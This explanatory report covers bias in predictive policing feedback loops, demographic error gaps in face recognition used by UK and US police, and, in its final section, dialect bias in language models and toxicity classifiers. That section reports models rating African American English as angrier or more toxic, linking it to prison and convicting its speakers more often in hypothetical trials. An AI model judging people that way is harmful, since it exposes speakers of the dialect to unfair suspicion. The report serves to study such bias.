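To add feedback, they assumed that police would record 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, though nobody had measured how much extra drug crime such patrols would find. The predicted crime rate in the targeted squares then rose further and further above the rate elsewhere.

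Ensign and colleagues used the Oakland data to test their correction on the two regions with the most recorded drug incidents, 609 in one and 379 in the other. The drug-use estimates implied that the busier region should get 56.7% of patrols. When the urn model used only discovered incidents, it moved towards sending that region 100% of patrols within 1,000 simulated days. With the correction, the share settled near 56.7%. PredPol's allocations swung widely from run to run over 300 simulated years. With the correction, they varied around 56.7% but remained noisy.

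Critics of the Oakland study say that people don't necessarily commit drug crimes where they live. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* responds that about 65% of the incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. It adds that the feedback loop would appear even if the original data were representative. The more serious objection is that PredPol's makers say they exclude drug offences. Lum and Isaac showed what could happen if a department used the algorithm on drug records, not what departments were doing with it.

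### Unequal reporting in Bogotá

Leaving incidents that police discover on patrol out of the data would remove the feedback loop but not necessarily the bias. If a district has 100 robberies and residents report 20% of them, police will have 20 records. A district with 60 robberies and a 50% reporting rate will have 30, so it will look more dangerous and get more patrols.

Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated this problem in Bogotá, Colombia. They used a survey of about 10,000 residents to get the rates of victimisation and reporting in the city's 19 urban districts. They then generated artificial crimes to match, kept only those that victims would have reported, and trained a model similar to PredPol on the rest. The model came from the same family as the one that generated the crimes,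 so the test was close to a best case for the software.

In the simulation, predicted hot spots moved away from high-crime districts where people reported little and towards districts where people reported more. Some places got too many patrols and others too few. A much simpler model that averaged past crime counts had the same problem. The simulated officers didn't discover any crimes themselves, so unequal reporting alone caused the errors.

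The effect on minority neighbourhoods is hard to predict. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study in which victims reported 44% of assaults by Black offenders on Black victims, compared with 25 to 33% for other racial combinations, even though Black Americans trust the police less. Poor neighbourhoods have lower reporting rates for simple assault but not for robbery or aggravated assault. A model trained on reports could therefore send too many patrols to a Black neighbourhood for one type of crime and too few to a poor neighbourhood for another.

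Policing can also change how much people trust the police. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites evidence that people report more crime when they see the police as just and legitimate. If heavy patrols damaged that trust, reports could fall and the software would send fewer officers, even if crime stayed the same.

Few cities have surveys as detailed as Bogotá's. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes looking for districts whose reporting patterns differ from those of otherwise similar districts. A police department can use this method to decide where to investigate, but not to estimate how much crime is missing from the records.

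### Hot spots in random data

Feedback between predictions and recorded crime can make hot spots appear where none exist. In *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022) scattered simulated crimes at random over a grid of 1,600 squares. They assumed that police would normally record about 30% of crimes, and more in squares where the software predicted a high rate. Within 48 simulated days, the squares had separated into heavily policed and lightly policed groups, although the crimes themselves were still random. A square that had a few extra crimes by chance attracted police, who then recorded more crime there.

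Chapman and colleagues blamed the hot spots in their simulation on PredPol's aftershock model, which expects crime to cluster. But when they removed the extra police recording, PredPol correctly treated random crime as random, which suggests that the hot spots came from feedback. Semsar and colleagues, who later ran a simulation of Baltimore, object that Chapman's simulation sent police to only the ten top-ranked areas, so hot spots would have formed even if the model had ranked every area the same. The limited number of patrols could then explain the result. This objection may not fully apply, because Chapman and colleagues say the chance of recording a crime rose gradually with its predicted rate.

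The amount of simulated crime matters too. One version had 16,000 crimes a day, or ten in every square. When Chapman and colleagues used more realistic numbers based on British police data, the feedback loop was weaker, but the predictions also bore little relation to where crime happened.

### Baltimore and ordinary hot-spot policing

Police concentrated on hot spots long before they had prediction software, so a fair test should compare the software with the maps that analysts would otherwise use. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Prabhu and colleagues (2026) used real crime records from Baltimore to compare the PredPol software with two density maps, which show where past crimes were concentrated. One map used the last month's crime and the other at least a year's. Each method allocated officers for 300 simulated days in eight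 scenarios, which varied the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents reported any crimes.

All the methods had feedback problems. Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crime in seven of the eight scenarios. In six of them it also had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in policing relative to crime. But its allocation across individual neighbourhoods became more unequal over time in all eight scenarios, compared with six for the one-month map and three for the long-term map. By the last day, the long-term map was the most accurate in six scenarios.

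These differences were sometimes small. In tests with several reporting rates, PredPol was about 28% more accurate than the one-month map but only 5% more accurate than the long-term one, so much of its advantage over the one-month map may have come from using more data. The one-month map also became biased faster than PredPol on two of the four measures.

The direction of the bias depended on the crimes in the data. When PredPol used records of all crimes, its patrols drifted towards White neighbourhoods in most scenarios. Mount Vernon and Canton, both mostly White, were among the places that got a larger share of police than of crime. When PredPol used only aggravated assaults, patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods. In most simulations, Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average.

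Semsar and colleagues treated the city's records as a complete list of crimes, so their simulation could not reveal bias already in those records. They also gave each officer a 50% chance of detecting any crime in the neighbourhood they were patrolling. Real patrols detect a far smaller share, so the simulation probably exaggerates the feedback loop.

Police can create a similar loop without any software. González, De Martini and colleagues (2025), in *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions*, tested 182 captains in Colombia's national police, many of whom had allocated patrols. The captains saw how many crimes were reported in each of two fictional neighbourhoods and what share of crimes residents reported, and earned money for guessing which neighbourhood had more crime. For example, a neighbourhood with 100 reports and a 50% reporting rate has more crime (200 crimes)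 than one with 120 reports and a 75% rate (160 crimes).

The captains were right 77% of the time when the place with more reports also had more crime, but only 41% of the time when they had to adjust for the reporting rate. In another version, one city started with a higher reporting rate, and choosing a city raised its rate in the next round. In that version, 37% of the captains kept overpredicting crime in the same city, although both cities had equal amounts of crime.

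González and colleagues also gave the captains advice from an algorithm that corrected for reporting rates. On average the advice did not help, because the captains who ignored reporting rates also overrode the algorithm. A correction like the one for the urn might therefore fix a department's software without changing where its officers go.

### Field trials

None of these simulations includes the possibility that patrols prevent crime. If officers deter burglars, reports from the squares they patrol should fall, and the software should start sending officers elsewhere, which would correct the loop.

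Field trials of predictive patrols have had mixed results. Akpinar and colleagues describe a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, where crime did not fall significantly, and another in Pittsburgh, where serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-standing ones. The Pittsburgh police made only four arrests in 20,000 hot-spot patrols, too few to have driven a strong feedback loop, although officers may have recorded other incidents.

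The most direct evidence on race comes from a randomised trial in Los Angeles. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed arrests in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, officers received a map of 20 squares to patrol for burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Each day was randomly assigned to use squares chosen by either PredPol's algorithm or a police analyst, and the officers did not know which. Founders of PredPol took part in the research.

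The racial makeup of arrests did not differ significantly between days when analysts chose the squares to patrol and days when the software did. In Southwest, the division with the most arrests, Black people accounted for 66% of arrests on analyst days and 67% on software days. Arrests were about twice as common in the software's squares as in the analysts', but so was reported crime.

| Division | Arrests in analysts' squares | Arrests in software's squares | Arrests per 100 crimes, analysts | Arrests per 100 crimes, software |
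|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 (adjusted for fewer days) | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Police made too few arrests inside the squares to rule out a moderate racial effect. In Southwest's squares, the Black share of arrests was 70% with the analysts' maps and 76% with the software's, a difference that could easily be due to chance but could also be real.

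The trial compared software with analysts, so it could not show whether either was fair. If both sent too many officers to Black neighbourhoods, arrests would have looked equally skewed on the days that used software and the days that used analysts. Brantingham and colleagues also had no data on stops and searches that did not lead to arrest. In Los Angeles, only about 1.6% of police contacts with the public end in an arrest.

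The trial was also not a good test of long-run feedback. Software days and analyst days alternated within the same divisions, so any extra crime that police recorded on a software day would have been available to the analysts afterwards. Brantingham and colleagues limit their conclusion to software that uses reported property crime, and say there may be reason for pessimism if a department uses arrests or discretionary offences instead.

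### PredPol's predictions in 38 places

Journalists at The Markup and Gizmodo later obtained PredPol's actual predictions, which the company had left unprotected online. They analysed 5.9 million predictions for 38 American cities and counties from 2018 to January 2021. Los Angeles had stopped using the software by April 2020, but 17 of the 38 places were still receiving predictions at the end of the period.

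In 32 places, Black or Latino residents made up a larger share of the most-targeted neighbourhoods than of the whole jurisdiction. Low-income households were over-represented in the most-targeted neighbourhoods in 27 places, and white residents were over-represented in the least-targeted neighbourhoods in 28. But in eight places, the most-targeted neighbourhoods were whiter than average.

The journalists compared predictions with who lived in each neighbourhood, but they had no independent measure of how much crime happened there. Their analysis shows that patrols would have fallen unequally if officers had followed the software, but not whether the cause was biased records or real differences in victimisation. A study led by one of PredPol's founders had found that the software would have given Latino areas of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as White areas. The researchers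 also found a way to reduce the gap, though it made the predictions less accurate. The company did not adopt it. Its chief executive said the change would have reduced protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims, an argument that relies on the differences in victimisation being real.

The Markup also looked for signs that the predictions changed what police did. In the 11 departments that provided arrest data, arrest rates in the targeted areas were the same on days with a prediction as on days without one. Either officers often ignored the software or their extra patrols led to few arrests, and in both cases a feedback loop driven by arrest data would have been weak. The journalists could not tell which, because only one department provided more than a few days of records on when officers had responded to predictions. Those records were so sparse that the journalists doubted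 their accuracy.

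## Does face recognition make more mistakes with some groups?

Most face recognition systems wrongly match women, Black people and Asian people more often than they wrongly match white men. The gap varies widely between products and settings, and the best software can make no errors on a small test. Systems also miss correct matches more often for some groups than for others, but those differences are usually smaller.

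Researchers can measure these mistakes more directly than bias in crime prediction, because there is a definite answer to whether two photographs show the same person, while police records may be wrong about who offended.

### How software compares two faces

The template that a neural network makes from each photograph is a vector, an ordered list of often several hundred numbers. The numbers don't correspond to simple measurements such as the length of a nose. The network learns to produce them by training on pairs of photographs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. The training program adjusts the network's settings to raise a pair's similarity score when both photographs show the same person and lower it when they show different people. After training on millions of photographs, the network can produce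 similar vectors for two pictures of one person in different light or at different ages, even if that person was not in the training data.

A common similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If the software first scales every vector to a length of 1, it can calculate the cosine by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. If each vector had only two numbers, photographs with the vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.48 + 0.48, or 0.96, while (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) would score −0.48 + 0.48, or 0. Vendors use different scales, so a score of 0.8 in one product can't be compared with 0.8 in another.

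The software declares a match when the score exceeds the threshold. *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Howard, Laird and colleagues, 2022) defines the false match rate as the share of comparisons between different people that produce a match. A database search makes a huge number of these comparisons. If the false match rate were one in a million and each comparison were independent, a search of 180,000 photographs would have about a 16% chance of matching at least one wrong person. A search of 19 million would match 19 wrong people on average.

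Testers of search systems usually report the false positive identification rate, which is the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a match.

### Why one threshold gives unequal errors

Suppose researchers compare every pair of strangers in Group A, and the similarity scores form a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores for strangers in Group B form the same curve, moved up by half a standard deviation, because the network produces slightly more similar vectors for them. The two curves overlap by about 80%, so a typical pair from one group scores much like a typical pair from the other.

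False matches come only from the far right-hand end of each curve, where the difference matters much more. For a threshold t and a group with an average score m, the formula is:

false match rate = 1 − Φ(t − m)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Here m is 0 for Group A and 0.5 for Group B.

| Threshold | Group A | Group B | Ratio | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
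| 3 | 0.135% (1 in 741) | 0.621% (1 in 161) | 4.6 | 0.486 points |
| 4 | 0.0032% (1 in 31,600) | 0.0233% (1 in 4,300) | 7.3 | 0.020 points |

Raising the threshold from 3 to 4 protects people in both groups and removes 96% of the absolute gap between them, but it makes the ratio worse. A company that reports the gap and a critic who reports the ratio can therefore both be truthful while disagreeing about whether the disparity shrank or grew.

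Two proposed measures of fairness give conflicting results in the same way. The Fairness Discrepancy Rate, from the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, uses absolute gaps, with a score of 1 being perfectly fair. If it counts only false matches, it improves from 0.995 to 0.9998 when the threshold rises. The Inequity Rate, from scientists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses ratios, so it worsens from 4.6 to 7.3. Howard and colleagues also point out that a useful measure should still work when a group has no errors, but a ratio fails if that means dividing by zero.

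The absolute gap in error rates better indicates how many extra people a system will wrongly match today. The ratio may be more useful for predicting what will happen in harder conditions. Errors are common on bad photographs, and the Federation of American Scientists expects a high ratio on good photographs to persist on bad ones. A lower error rate can encourage police or shops to run far more searches, which may increase the total number of mistakes.

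A dispute over Amazon's Rekognition software centred on the choice of threshold. The American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, used the default threshold of 80% to compare members of Congress with police mugshots and got 28 false matches, disproportionately of people of colour. Amazon replied that it recommended 99% for law enforcement, and that the mix of people in the mugshot database might explain the racial disparity. Both points could be right, but a police force could also have left the software on its default setting.

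### From Gender Shades to the NIST tests

*Gender Shades* (2018), the study that made this problem famous, tested software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, not software that matches faces. Led by the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, it found that the software did much worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. A program could misjudge a woman's gender and still correctly match two photographs of her, so the study could not show whether police searches had the same fault.

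NIST tested face matching for demographic differences at the end of 2019, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. One part of the study tested 126 algorithms on American police mugshots of eight groups, divided by race and sex. For each algorithm, NIST set a threshold that gave one group a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, then applied it to the other seven.

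NIST's continuing tests still show large gaps. NIST measures false positive rates using more than a billion pairs of good-quality photographs, each showing two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. The Federation of American Scientists analysed the results as of March 2025 and found that, among the ten best systems, the average false positive rate was about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times higher for women than for men, and 2.9 times higher for people over 65 than for people aged 20 to 35. People from South and East Asia also had higher false positive rates than Eastern Europeans. More recent data on somewhat different tasks showed similar levels of bias.

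The ratios are much larger when these characteristics are combined. The best system overall wrongly matched West African women over 65 about one time in 50, compared with one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. Differences in missed matches were relatively small.

The software can produce a ratio of 23 and still tell most West Africans apart. If scores followed bell curves and the lower error rate were 1 in 100,000, a shift of about three-quarters of a standard deviation would be enough to produce that ratio. Real scores won't follow the curve exactly, especially at the extremes, but a modest difference in average similarity can still cause a large difference in false matches.

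NIST's exact ratios are open to doubt. NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for race, and cameras and lighting differ between countries. Some visa photographs may carry the wrong name, so a correct match between two pictures of one person can be counted as false. The most narrowly defined groups have the least data, which makes their error rates uncertain, and the ratio of two uncertain rates is more uncertain still. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told the Federation of American Scientists that the racial gap it sees in practice is a factor of about 1.5. No published test supports that figure, but the gap in practice may differ from NIST's ratios, which describe a particular set of photographs.

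Companies can reduce the gap. The Federation looked at companies that had submitted at least four versions of their software to NIST. Some had cut both the absolute gap and the ratio within two or three years. For others, the ratio stayed the same or rose, even as overall accuracy improved.

### What causes the gaps

Unbalanced training data is the most familiar explanation. A network trained on few faces from one group may not learn to distinguish them well, and so give them similar vectors. Labeled Faces in the Wild, an influential early collection of news photographs, was 77.5% men. The best evidence is a 2011 study in which algorithms developed in Western countries did better on white faces and those developed in East Asia did better on East Asian faces. Microsoft also quickly made its gender classifier more accurate for Black women after *Gender Shades* by balancing its training data.

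Training on equal numbers of faces from each group doesn't guarantee equal accuracy. A dataset called BUPT-Balancedface included the same number of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces, but researchers later noticed that the Asian and Indian faces took up more of the frame. In some experiments, networks trained on balanced data were still more accurate for some groups than others, and a less balanced dataset occasionally produced a fairer system. Companies rarely disclose what they train on, so outsiders can't tell how much of the accuracy gap in a commercial product comes from its training data.

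Poor images mainly cause missed matches, because blur or shadow makes two pictures of the same person look different. They can also cause false matches, when the software matches blurred images of two different people. Darker skin can need different lighting to show the structure of a face, so poor lighting may affect some groups more. A review in Scotland found that many custody photographs were too poor for effective matching, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*.

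The make-up of the database matters even if the software is equally accurate for every group. Most false matches are between people of the same ethnicity and sex. If police hold photographs of a large share of one community, a search for someone from that community compares their face with more potential lookalikes. A community whose members were arrested disproportionately often in the past can therefore face more false matches now.

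### The tests of Britain's police database

British police use face recognition software to search their 19 million custody images through the Police National Database, and the government has published unusually detailed tests of the software. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers version 5.5 of Cognitec's program. That version dates from 2020, and Cognitec had updated the program several times before the results came out, according to Biometric Update.

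The test used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. Testers searched for them among about 180,000 real custody images, divided equally between Asian, Black and white men and women. In 3,513 searches, the database included a custody-style photograph of the volunteer, and with no threshold the software ranked the right person first in all but three. The false positive rates come from another 3,914 searches, in which the volunteer was not in the database.

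| Threshold | True positive rate, everyone | False positive rate, white | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

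At a threshold of 0.80, almost all the false positives for Black volunteers came from searches for women. The false positive rate for Black men was lower than for Asian men (5.3%) or Asian women (3.0%). The rate was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for people over 41 (0.1%). The software was no worse at finding Black people who were in the database. Its true positive rate at this threshold was 99.2% for Black volunteers and 98.7% for white ones.

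The results follow the pattern of the two bell curves. As the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the gap between the false match rates for Black and white volunteers shrinks from 39 percentage points to about 5, but the ratio between them rises from 4 to more than 100. The ratio at 0.80 is very imprecise. White volunteers probably accounted for about 1,600 of the searches, so their rate of 0.04% represents roughly one false match, and a second would have halved the ratio. The gap is still too large to be due to chance.

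When a retrospective search produces a false positive, the person at risk is usually the stranger whose custody photograph the software returns, rather than the person in the CCTV image. That stranger may become a suspect. The National Physical Laboratory estimated who these strangers would be if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, about 13% of searches for people who aren't in the database would return someone else's photograph.

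| Group | Share of searches | Share of wrong top matches |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

Black women's share of the wrong matches would be nine times their share of the people police were looking for. White men would still be the largest group among the wrong matches, because police search for them so often. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people in the search images can matter more than bias in the algorithm.

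These figures can't be applied directly to real searches. The test database had equal numbers of people from each group and was about a hundredth the size of the national one. If the real database has the same demographic mix as recent arrests, it contains about 13 million photographs of white men and 190,000 of Black women. Both groups would have more potential lookalikes than in the test, but the increase would be far greater for white men, which would tend to narrow the gap. The volunteers' photographs were also mostly sharp and well framed, unlike many CCTV stills.

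The government has also not revealed which threshold police use, but the laboratory's *Summary* gives a true positive rate of over 99% for the operational setting. In the laboratory's tests, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower reached that rate, so police have probably been using a setting at which the disparities are substantial. The *Summary* mentions only "a limited set of circumstances" in which some groups are more likely to appear wrongly in the results.

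### A higher threshold, for one month

Police chiefs learned of the problem in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. According to internal documents described in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates forces, then raised the threshold for a match enough to greatly reduce the bias. The change also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

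The published figures don't separate correct matches from false ones, so that fall doesn't show how many criminals the police would have missed. Police in Scotland ran 3,813 searches of the national database in 2023–24, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, and only about 2% of face searches produced a match. If forces elsewhere had similar results, most of the possible matches that disappeared were probably false.

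Some were surely correct, though. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 in the laboratory lowered the true positive rate from 99% to 92%, and the loss would be larger with blurred CCTV images, which produce lower scores for everyone. A threshold of 0.85 might have been a compromise. In the laboratory, it kept the true positive rate at 97.4% while reducing the false positive rate for Black volunteers from 5.5% to 0.6%. The police would have needed to test it on real CCTV images to know how many correct matches they would lose.

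The council acknowledged in its documents that the higher threshold reduced bias by race, age and sex, but said it had a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of London's face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. For the police, a higher threshold meant more unsolved crimes, which also have victims. But they chose to accept a known disparity without telling the public or the regulator responsible for personal data.

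That regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the office earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. She asked the Home Office for urgent clarification. According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the government's planned watchdog would have powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. It could act on a problem like this only if it had the test results.

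### The human check

The Home Office's main defence is that trained operators, and then investigators, review every match. The *Summary* states that these safeguards predate the laboratory's findings. Police reissued their training and guidance after the findings. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, though nobody knows how many people they had questioned after a false match.

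Human review can prevent harm, but it does not necessarily remove a disparity. If operators rejected 90% of false matches in every group, the rates at a threshold of 0.80 would fall to 0.55% for Black people and 0.004% for white people. Far fewer people would be at risk, but the ratio would be the same. To remove the disparity, operators would have to reject a larger share of false matches for Black faces than for white ones. People are generally worse at recognising faces of other races, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that they tend to struggle with the same images as the software. The laboratory did not test the operators, and police inspectors later found that some investigators treated search results as evidence instead of as a lead.

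### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia, and the National Physical Laboratory tested it on the same volunteers for its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). The highest score for two different people was 3,051, and the lowest for two pictures of the same person was 3,981. With any threshold between those scores, the algorithm found every volunteer and produced no false positives in any group.

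Differences appeared again outside that range. The laboratory tried a looser threshold of 2,010, which produced false positives in 5% of searches overall, and a stricter one of 7,727, which found 95% of the people in the database.

| Group | False positive rate at 2,010 | True positive rate at 7,727 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 3.5% | 95.2% |
| Asian | 6.3% | 97.4% |
| Black | 6.6% | 92.5% |
| Black women | 9.1% | 90.2% |
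| Black men | 3.6% | 95.3% |

The ethnic differences in false positives were not statistically significant, and they were far smaller than Cognitec's. But with only 401 volunteers, the test could easily have missed a moderate real difference. The ethnic differences in true positives at the stricter threshold were statistically significant.

The new algorithm is plainly better on these photographs. Whether it will be free of bias in police use depends on whether a gap remains between the highest score for two strangers, 3,051 in this test, and the lowest score for a correct match, 3,981. Blurred images will lower the scores of correct matches, and a database a hundred times larger will contain closer lookalikes, which will raise the highest scores between strangers. If the two ranges overlap, any threshold will produce errors, and they may again be unequal. The test produced no false positives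 in 3,914 searches, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,300, or higher, because many searches used the same person's face.

Tests by NIST also offer some support for the algorithm. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reports that its software ranked first in searches of up to 12 million people and was in the top tier for fairness in false positives. But the company chose which results to publicise, and its latest submission to NIST may differ from the version the Home Office bought. In its *Summary*, the government promises to base the settings on the laboratory's evidence and to monitor fairness in use. If the monitoring results are published, they would provide the missing test on real police images.

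The Home Office expected to bring the new algorithm into service in 2026, after operational tests early in the year, but it is unclear whether police are using it yet. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, reports that in November the police inspectorate was still describing the retrospective search algorithm as more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. That fits the Cognitec software much better than it fits the laboratory results for its replacement, so police were probably still using the old algorithm when the inspectors examined it.

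## Are language models biased when they judge what is suspicious?

Language models often judge a message more harshly in African American English than in standard American English, even when the meaning is the same. Tests on models available in early 2026 still found this bias. There is less evidence on images, and it is less consistent. In one experiment with home security videos, models did not recommend calling the police more often for darker-skinned people, but two of them gave answers that varied with the racial make-up of the neighbourhood.

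Unlike a crime prediction model, a language model used as a monitor may never have been trained on police records. Developers first train it to predict the next word in huge amounts of web text, a stage called pretraining. They then tune it, often by having people rate its answers and rewarding the kind those people prefer. A school can ask the finished model whether a pupil's message is a threat and treat a "yes" as an alert. Vision-language models also accept images, and a monitor could handle phone calls by transcribing them first.

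Bias can enter at each stage of building and using a language model. Web text contains racial stereotypes and mocking imitations of Black speech, but little genuine African American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research finding that the dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major training datasets, partly because quality filters remove so much of it. Another study it cites found that reward models, which score a model's answers during tuning, often give higher scores to other kinds of English. The wording of the request also matters, because a model may report no crime in a video and still recommend calling the police.

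### Toxicity detectors

Researchers found dialect bias in moderation software before chatbots became common. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained classifiers on two collections of tweets that online workers had labelled. One classifier wrongly marked 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English more typical of white users. The other wrongly marked tweets as abusive at rates of 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively.

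The first classifier was still more accurate overall on African American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%). This is probably because workers had labelled so many of the African American English tweets offensive that a classifier could do well by calling nearly all of them offensive. Anyone who compared only overall accuracy would have thought the classifier was biased against white-aligned English.

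The workers' labels were part of the problem, an example of label bias. In a separate experiment with 1,351 tweets, workers who saw only the text said that tweets in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of their judgements. That fell to 33.1% when the researchers told workers the dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. The drop may partly reflect some workers' wish to avoid seeming prejudiced. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found the original bias more widely, in classifiers trained on five datasets rather than two.

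### Dialect and hypothetical trials

The best-known study of dialect bias in language models is *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). It adapted the matched guise method from linguistics, in which people hear the same message in two dialects and judge the speakers. The researchers gave 12 models tweets such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", along with versions in standard English. They also used unpaired tweets, because speakers of different dialects often write about different things.

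For each tweet, the researchers measured how likely the model was to describe its author with a particular word. One way to express the difference is:

association with the dialect = average of log [P(word | African American English) ÷ P(word | standard English)]

If a model gives "aggressive" a 3% probability after one dialect version of a text and 2% after the other, the score is the logarithm of their ratio, about 0.41. A score of zero would mean that dialect made no difference. The words that the models linked most strongly to African American English included "lazy", "stupid" and "dirty".

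The researchers then invented criminal trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When the researchers told the models that the defendant had committed murder, the models chose the death penalty for 27.7% of defendants who used African American English and 22.8% of those who used standard English.

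No court would decide a case this way, and ten of the 12 models were versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, which are old and small by current standards. But GPT-4 also convicted more often when the defendant used African American English. Hofmann and colleagues also tested texts with errors and texts in other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and found that neither unusual spelling nor non-standard grammar explained the results.

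### Why open and hidden bias can differ

When the researchers named African Americans directly, the same models mostly gave favourable descriptions. Tuning seems to have widened the gap between these descriptions and those of speakers of the dialect. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the words for African Americans rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, which developers had tuned with human feedback. For speakers of the dialect, it was −1.15 in GPT-3 and −1.03 in GPT-3.5, a difference that could be due to chance.

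Hofmann and colleagues argue that developers recognise open racism and try to remove it from training data and answers, but rarely look for prejudice about dialect. A model can learn not to insult a named group. A tweet that says "I be so happy" names no group, so it may not trigger that learned response, but the model still draws on whatever it associated with the grammar during pretraining. Dialect then works as a proxy for race, much as a postcode can in a crime model. The appearance of a street in a video could also act as a proxy.

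However, tuning does not always remove open bias. *Aligning to What?* (2025) found that every model it tested made unfavourable associations with African Americans, even when the prompt named the group.

Telling a model which dialect it is reading does not reliably reduce its bias either, although similar information made human workers more lenient. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on traits such as aggression and politeness. Naming the dialect reduced the bias in two of them when the models rated each tweet separately, but increased it in two when the models saw both versions together.

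### Have newer models improved?

The broadest recent test comes from *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026). Between January and March 2026, Törnberg asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about short texts. One experiment changed only the name of the person introducing themselves, and the other changed only the dialect. The table gives the average change in "yes" answers, in percentage points.

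| Judgement | Black name instead of white name | African American English instead of standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Hireable | +3.1 | −30.5 |
| Self-disciplined | −6.0 | −14.8 |
| Educated speaker | −2.0 | −68.8 |
| Professional tone | −0.9 | −77.4 |

The models slightly favoured Black names for hiring, the reverse of what experiments with human employers have found. Törnberg suggests that developers may have overcorrected for a well-known test of discrimination while doing little to change how the models respond to dialect.

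Judgments of anger and toxicity matter more for surveillance than judgments of professional tone. All 19 models were more likely to call a message angry if it was in African American English, by 15 points on average, and 18 were more likely to call it toxic, by 9 points. The difference in anger was statistically significant in nine models. These results come from only 20 pairs of confrontational messages, and Törnberg made the African American English versions by applying a list of grammatical features, so the gaps might be larger or smaller for real messages.

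Some models were much worse than others. Llama 4 Maverick associated 22% of the introductions in African American English with prison, and none of those in standard English.

*Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026), a smaller replication, also found large differences between models. Models chose adjectives to describe the writer of each sentence in 15 pairs, with one sentence in African American English and the other in standard English. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose "lazy" for ten of the writers who used African American English and three who used standard English. Phi-4 Mini had a smaller gap overall. However, some pairs differed in more than dialect. For example, "I am exhausted" became "I be tired as hell", which is also ruder.

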